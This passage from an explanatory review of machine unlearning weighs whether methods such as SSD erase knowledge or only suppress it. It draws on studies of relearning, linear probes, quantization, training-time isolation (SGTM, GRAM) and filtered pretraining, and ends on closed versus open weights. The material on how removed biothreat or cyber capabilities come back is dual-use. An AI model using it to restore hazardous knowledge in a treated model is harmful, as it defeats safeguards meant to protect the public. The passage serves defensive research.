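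They then made every model forget biology by the same amount and measured how much worse each became at predicting other articles. With two of the three unlearning methods, including RMU, the least entangled models were damaged about a quarter as much as the most entangled one. With the third method, the most entangled model was damaged about 1.3 times as much as the least entangled ones, and the results for different models overlapped. Performance on articles about medicine, chemistry and the environment was harder to protect than performance on subjects further from biology.

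Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that SGTM may have changed more about the models than entanglement. They also measured entanglement in activations and didn't test SSD. But SSD should be at least as sensitive to entanglement as the methods they tested, since it can only spare a shared weight or shrink it for both subjects. It is more likely to shrink the weight if the retain set contains little biology, as Wikipedia text in general does.

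### Choosing the location during training

Because the weights are hard to find after training, some researchers decide in advance where the knowledge will go. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced the general idea of controlling which parts of a network learn from which data. In one demonstration, they tied the word "California" to one chosen dimension of a model's activations. Related words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" also ended up close to it, although the researchers had not specified this.

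Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed SGTM from this idea as a way to remove knowledge. In their Wikipedia experiment, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in each layer for biology. Training then treated articles in three ways:

- Biology articles passed through the whole network but changed only the reserved weights.
- A random tenth of the other articles passed through the network with the reserved weights switched off, so that the model learned to manage without them.
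- The remaining articles trained the whole network as usual.

At the end, Shilov and colleagues set the reserved weights to zero. At the same level of general performance, the resulting model was worse at predicting biology text than one trained without the biology articles. The removal was also hard to reverse, taking 350 steps of further training to undo, compared with 50 for a model treated with RMU. The method reduced general performance by about as much as losing 5% of the training computation would.

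SGTM can beat leaving the articles out because articles filed under other subjects also contain biology, which a filter misses. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise, unlabelled biology tends to update them too. Shilov and colleagues measured this effect in a model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the language to remove. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about one million tokens of it. The effect eases the problem of partial discovery, as REM does by drawing corrupted data into neurons added after training.

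Shilov and colleagues judged these small models too weak for a meaningful WMDP test. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) went further in both model size and subject matter. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module to every layer for each sensitive subject. Text on virology always trains the virology module and only sometimes the shared weights. The developer removes virology by deleting its module, and could give a vetted laboratory the same model with the module left in.

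In an 800-million-weight model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, deleting a module worked about as well as never training the model on that subject. When half of the training data had no labels, deletion worked better than filtering out the labelled part. In tests on models of up to five billion weights, the larger models fell further behind normally trained models of the same size on the deleted subject. But Roland and colleagues point out that the larger models were still better at that subject in absolute terms than the smaller ones. They measured only how well the models predicted text. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, has not applied it to its production models.

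SGTM and GRAM show that developers can make knowledge separable during training, not that it is already separable in a model trained normally. SSD has to find a boundary between hazardous and ordinary biology that normal training isn't designed to create. A developer who has created that boundary can delete the reserved weights directly, without SSD's importance scores. But the developer must control the original training and decide beforehand which subjects to isolate, so the approach can't be used on models that already exist.

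The question may remain unsettled for future models too. Roland and colleagues leave open whether some dangerous capabilities can be cleanly separated from general ones. Virology, for example, may be too closely tied to the rest of biology. If they can't be separated, even filtering the training data would remove too much useful knowledge, and a module whose training relied on the same separation would have the same problem.

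## Whether the knowledge is erased or only suppressed

The third premise is that shrinking the right weights erases a capability rather than hiding it. A method has erased knowledge if the treated model is no closer to having it than a model that never learned it. It has only suppressed the knowledge if the model stops showing it but the weights still hold something that makes it easy to restore.

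Researchers usually test for this by relearning: they train the treated model a little further and see whether the knowledge returns. A return proves little by itself, because further training can also teach a model something new. A classifier that has never seen a rocket will learn to recognise rockets if someone shows it enough of them. The retrained model therefore needs the same further training, and the evidence of suppression is the difference:

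excess recovery = accuracy of the treated model after further training − accuracy of the retrained model after the same training

A difference near zero fits erasure, unless both models have simply reached the maximum.

### Forgotten pictures that come back

The clearest results come from image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain as a control. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) used a range of methods to make a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 forget 500 pictures of aeroplanes, a tenth of that class. They chose atypical pictures, which a model gets right mainly by memorising them. After unlearning, accuracy on these pictures fell to around 50%, close to that of a model retrained without them.

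They then trained the models further on the retain set alone. For several methods, accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose to nearly 100%, while the retrained model stayed at about 50%. The further training included none of the forgotten pictures, so the information about them must still have been in the treated models' weights.

A simple membership inference attack did not detect this. SCRUB trains a model to differ from the original model's outputs on the forget set and match them on the retain set. The attack scored 51.6% on the SCRUB model and 52.2% on the retrained model, where 50% is chance. Yet SCRUB was one of the methods whose forgotten pictures came back almost completely.

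The methods that resisted relearning had generally moved the weights further. Siddiqui and colleagues measured the straight-line distance between the original and the treated model:

distance = √( sum over all weights of (new value − old value)² )

They also tested models made by averaging the weights of the two in different proportions. Accuracy collapsed for some mixtures of the original and the retrained model, but not for mixtures of the original and the SCRUB-treated model, which suggests that SCRUB leaves the model in much the same region of weight space as before. Of the two measures, distance predicted resistance more reliably.

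Their remedy is to push the weights away from their original values. Weight Distortion adds random noise to every weight and then trains on the retain set to repair the damage. Weight Dist Reg trains on the retain set while rewarding distance from the original weights. After Weight Distortion, the model got 45.8% of the forgotten pictures right, and further training on the retain set raised this only to 58.6%. A single pass through the data during unlearning gave almost the same protection as 100 passes.

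The protection lowers accuracy. After Weight Distortion, the model scored 86.0% on new pictures, and 89.6% after the further training, whereas a model that had gone through one round of light fine-tuning scored 93.8%. In general, the methods that resisted relearning best had the lowest accuracy. The protection can also depend on a method's settings. When Siddiqui and colleagues moved Weight Dist Reg to a larger network without retuning it, the model's knowledge of the forgotten pictures returned.

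### SSD under the same kind of test

Siddiqui and colleagues tested SSD, but then trained the model on the retain set to give it a better chance of recovering its accuracy. They plot SSD's relearning results but do not give the figures, and they say that most of the existing methods behave alike. SSD's membership inference score, 53.8%, was close to the retrained model's.

SSD's arithmetic suggests that it moves a model only a short distance. It never pushes a weight past zero, so no weight can change by more than its own size. On the rocket task, SSD changed 1.7% of the weights. If those weights were of average size, the model moved at most √0.017, or about 13%, of the distance it would move if every weight were set to zero. Halving every weight, one of the cruder methods in the comparison, moves the model 50% of that distance before any repair.

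One objection is that distance counts every weight equally. Noise moves a model a long way by changing weights unrelated to the forget set, while a short move could be enough to erase the data if it changed exactly the weights that stored it. SSD is designed to make such a move, so its short distance is a reason to suspect that the data wasn't erased, but doesn't prove it.

A direct test of SSD gave an unfavourable result. *UnAct* (Muizz, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026) used SSD to make a ResNet-18 forget a whole class, then trained it for ten more steps, each using 5 or 25 pictures of the forgotten class mixed with pictures from retained classes. The table shows accuracy on the forgotten class, averaged over five choices of class. CIFAR-20 is CIFAR-100 with its 20 broad labels.

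| Data | Original | After SSD | SSD, 5 pictures a step | Retrained, 5 pictures a step | SSD, 25 pictures a step | Retrained, 25 pictures a step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.3% | 0% | 68.1% | 0% | 87.4% | 0% |
| CIFAR-20 | 89.0% | 0% | 41.3% | 0% | 52.2% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.0% | 0% | 40.2% | 1.2% | 52.2% | 6.6% |

The retrained model learned almost nothing from the same pictures, so nearly all of SSD's recovery is excess recovery. The experiment used one training seed and small pictures, but gaps of this size are unlikely to come from chance. On a Vision Transformer, the SSD model reached 33.6% accuracy on the forgotten class after five steps, while the retrained model stayed at zero. That comparison is less clear because the SSD model already recognised 14% of the class before those steps.

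Muizz and colleagues' own method, UnAct, weakens the units that respond most strongly to the forgotten class. The class was about as easy to recover after UnAct as after SSD, and they say that UnAct suppresses the class rather than erasing it.

They also tried blocking the output for the forgotten class without changing the rest of the network. For each treated model, they added up the differences in accuracy from the retrained model on the forgotten and retained classes. Blocking the output gave totals of 0.09, 0.25 and 0.33 percentage points on the three tasks, and SSD gave 0.29, 0.27 and 0.50. Blocking an output erases nothing inside the network, so SSD's close match to the retrained model's accuracy is not evidence that it erased the knowledge.

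### What a retrained model can recover

The retrained model recovered almost nothing in those ten steps. It recovers a great deal under other tests, which makes the treated models' scores look like weaker evidence that their knowledge was only suppressed.

An image classifier turns a picture into a set of features, and its last layer turns those features into a label. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) froze the features after unlearning and trained a new last layer on all the data, a test called a linear probe. Several methods had cut accuracy on the forgotten class to zero, yet the probe restored it almost to its original level. These methods had mostly changed the last layer so that it no longer assigned the forgotten label. When Gao and colleagues applied unlearning to the last layer only, the models usually scored about as well on the standard tests.

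But the probe also got 77% of the forgotten class right in a retrained CIFAR-10 model, which had never seen the class. Features learned from cats and lorries are useful for recognising other things. Muizz and colleagues found that a linear probe could still pick out the forgotten class almost perfectly after SSD, but without a retrained model's score for comparison, that result is weak evidence of what SSD left behind.

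Ha, Park and Yoon (2026), in *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, found that ordinary relearning, in which a model is briefly fine-tuned on a few forgotten pictures, mostly did not bring a class back. Where it did, it badly damaged the rest of the model. But when they rebuilt the last layer's entry for the class from the average features of five pictures, many of the same models recognised the class again. A relearning attempt may therefore fail because it is too weak, even when the model still holds the knowledge.

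Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, adjusted the last layer using artificial feature values instead of pictures, and used the treated model to help choose those values. They subtracted the retrained model's result from each method's result and counted only the excess as strong evidence that something remained from the original training.

None of these three studies includes SSD in its main comparison. The table gives accuracy on a forgotten CIFAR-10 class after each recovery test. SalUn assigns random labels to the forget set and trains only the weights most relevant to that set. NegGrad raises the model's error on the forget set, and NegGrad+ also keeps the error low on the retain set.

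| Recovery test | Retrained model | SalUn | NegGrad or NegGrad+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ha and colleagues, five pictures | 58.7% | 95.3% | 2.5% (NegGrad) |
| Gao and colleagues, linear probe | 77.4% | 92.6% | 67.1% (NegGrad+) |
| Dehghani and colleagues, no pictures | 32.7% | 80.9% | 23.1% (NegGrad+) |

SalUn leaves more information about the forgotten class than retraining does in all three tests. Like SSD, SalUn chooses weights by their gradients, but that may not be the reason, since applying random labels to the whole network gave nearly the same probe result (92.5%). Less of the class can be recovered after the NegGrad methods than from the retrained model, but in Ha and colleagues' experiment NegGrad also cut accuracy on the retained training pictures from 100% to 88%. On CIFAR-100, however, Dehghani and colleagues recovered more of the class after NegGrad+ (69%) than from the retrained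 model (47%).

Ha and colleagues argue that safety depends on whether anyone can quickly restore the forgotten class, regardless of where the leftover structure came from, so they do not aim to match the retrained model. Their method, Spotter, scatters the features of the forgotten class so that they no longer form a cluster. When the attack used five pictures, Spotter reduced recovery to 0.2% on CIFAR-10 and 3.0% on CIFAR-100, far below the retrained model, with almost no loss of accuracy on the other classes. However, they designed Spotter against this particular attack and offer no guarantee against others.

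### Relearning in language models

Language models rarely have a retrained control, because training one costs too much. When further training restored the cybersecurity score of a CUT-treated model, Li and colleagues concluded that CUT does not reduce the risk from models with public weights. But they used the forget set for that training, and it covers the subject, so some of the recovery could be new learning. Siddiqui and colleagues add that the phrasing of a question can change a language model's score.

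Quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits to save memory, can also bring back knowledge that a language model seemed to have lost. This is probably because unlearning changed each weight so little that rounding cancels the change. SSD may be safer because, at its standard settings, it shrinks every weight it selects by more than 90%, which is too large a change for rounding to cancel.

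Several groups have tried to make unlearning harder to reverse. In *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025), Sondej, Yang and colleagues change a weight only when removing the unwanted knowledge and preserving the rest would both move it in the same direction. They also simulate relearning during the unlearning process, so that the unlearning better withstands it. They report a 40% improvement over TAR, an earlier method built to resist tampering. TAR had added no protection in Siddiqui and colleagues' image classifiers, so resistance in one setting may not carry over to another.

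*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) addresses a flaw in how researchers compare such methods. They often report the rebound, which is the score after relearning minus the score before. If a method removed little knowledge, the model has little to regain, so the rebound can look small. The study therefore compares versions of a model whose scores after unlearning are nearly identical. Adding its technique, MCU, lowered the score after relearning on both datasets compared in this way, with similar damage to general text prediction. A smaller rebound than another method's is progress, but it does not show that the knowledge is as absent as it would be in a model that never learned it.

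### Starting from weights that never held the knowledge

A developer can avoid the problem by leaving hazardous text out of pretraining, the first stage in which a language model learns from a large collection of text. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered biothreat-related text out of the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times the resistance of existing methods applied after training. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

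Filtering doesn't help with a model that already exists, so Lee, Foote and colleagues propose distillation, in which a new model learns by imitating the outputs of an old one. Their paper, *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), begins with an experiment that bears on the third premise. They took a model that had the unwanted capability and trained it to imitate one that had never seen the unwanted data. If unlearning is judged only by outputs, this is about the best it could do. A little further training still brought the capability back, so the model had learned to behave like the clean one without losing what it knew.

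A student model with random initial weights contains no suppressed knowledge, and it learns only from the unlearned teacher's outputs, which don't reveal what the teacher has suppressed. Since training a student from scratch takes a lot of computation, Lee, Foote and colleagues also start from a copy of the unlearned model with noise added to its weights. More noise makes the student more resistant to relearning but takes more computation to repair, much as with Weight Distortion. At its strongest setting, on small language and arithmetic tasks, the method matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the computation that retraining took and labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

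Both approaches give up SSD's main advantage, which is that it takes seconds or minutes. SSD could in principle produce the unlearned teacher for distillation, but the student would also copy the damage. Zephyr would be a poor teacher after SSD, for example, because it lost half of its general knowledge.

### Closed and open weights

Suppression can still be useful when users cannot alter the weights. Users who can only send prompts to a model on a company's servers cannot fine-tune it, rebuild a layer or quantize it. Suppression then only has to prevent prompts from recovering the knowledge, which is a lower standard than erasure but still hard to meet.

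The company would have to be careful when updating the model. Siddiqui and colleagues' classifiers recovered forgotten pictures after training on harmless data, so routine fine-tuning might unintentionally undo the unlearning in a language model. A single test before release would miss this. Suppression also depends on withholding access to the weights. A service that lets customers fine-tune the model gives them some of that access, and a thief who copies the weights gets all of it.

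Anyone can download and train an open-weight model, and the developer can neither see this happen nor take the model back. Protection then depends on how much data, skill and computation it takes to restore the knowledge. Ten training steps brought back much of a class after SSD, while the filtered language models resisted thousands of steps. These figures come from very different models and tasks, so their ratio means little, but someone releasing weights would want recovery to take closer to thousands of steps than ten. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found with their filtered models that even a model that never learned the material can use it when a user pastes it into the prompt or a search tool finds it.
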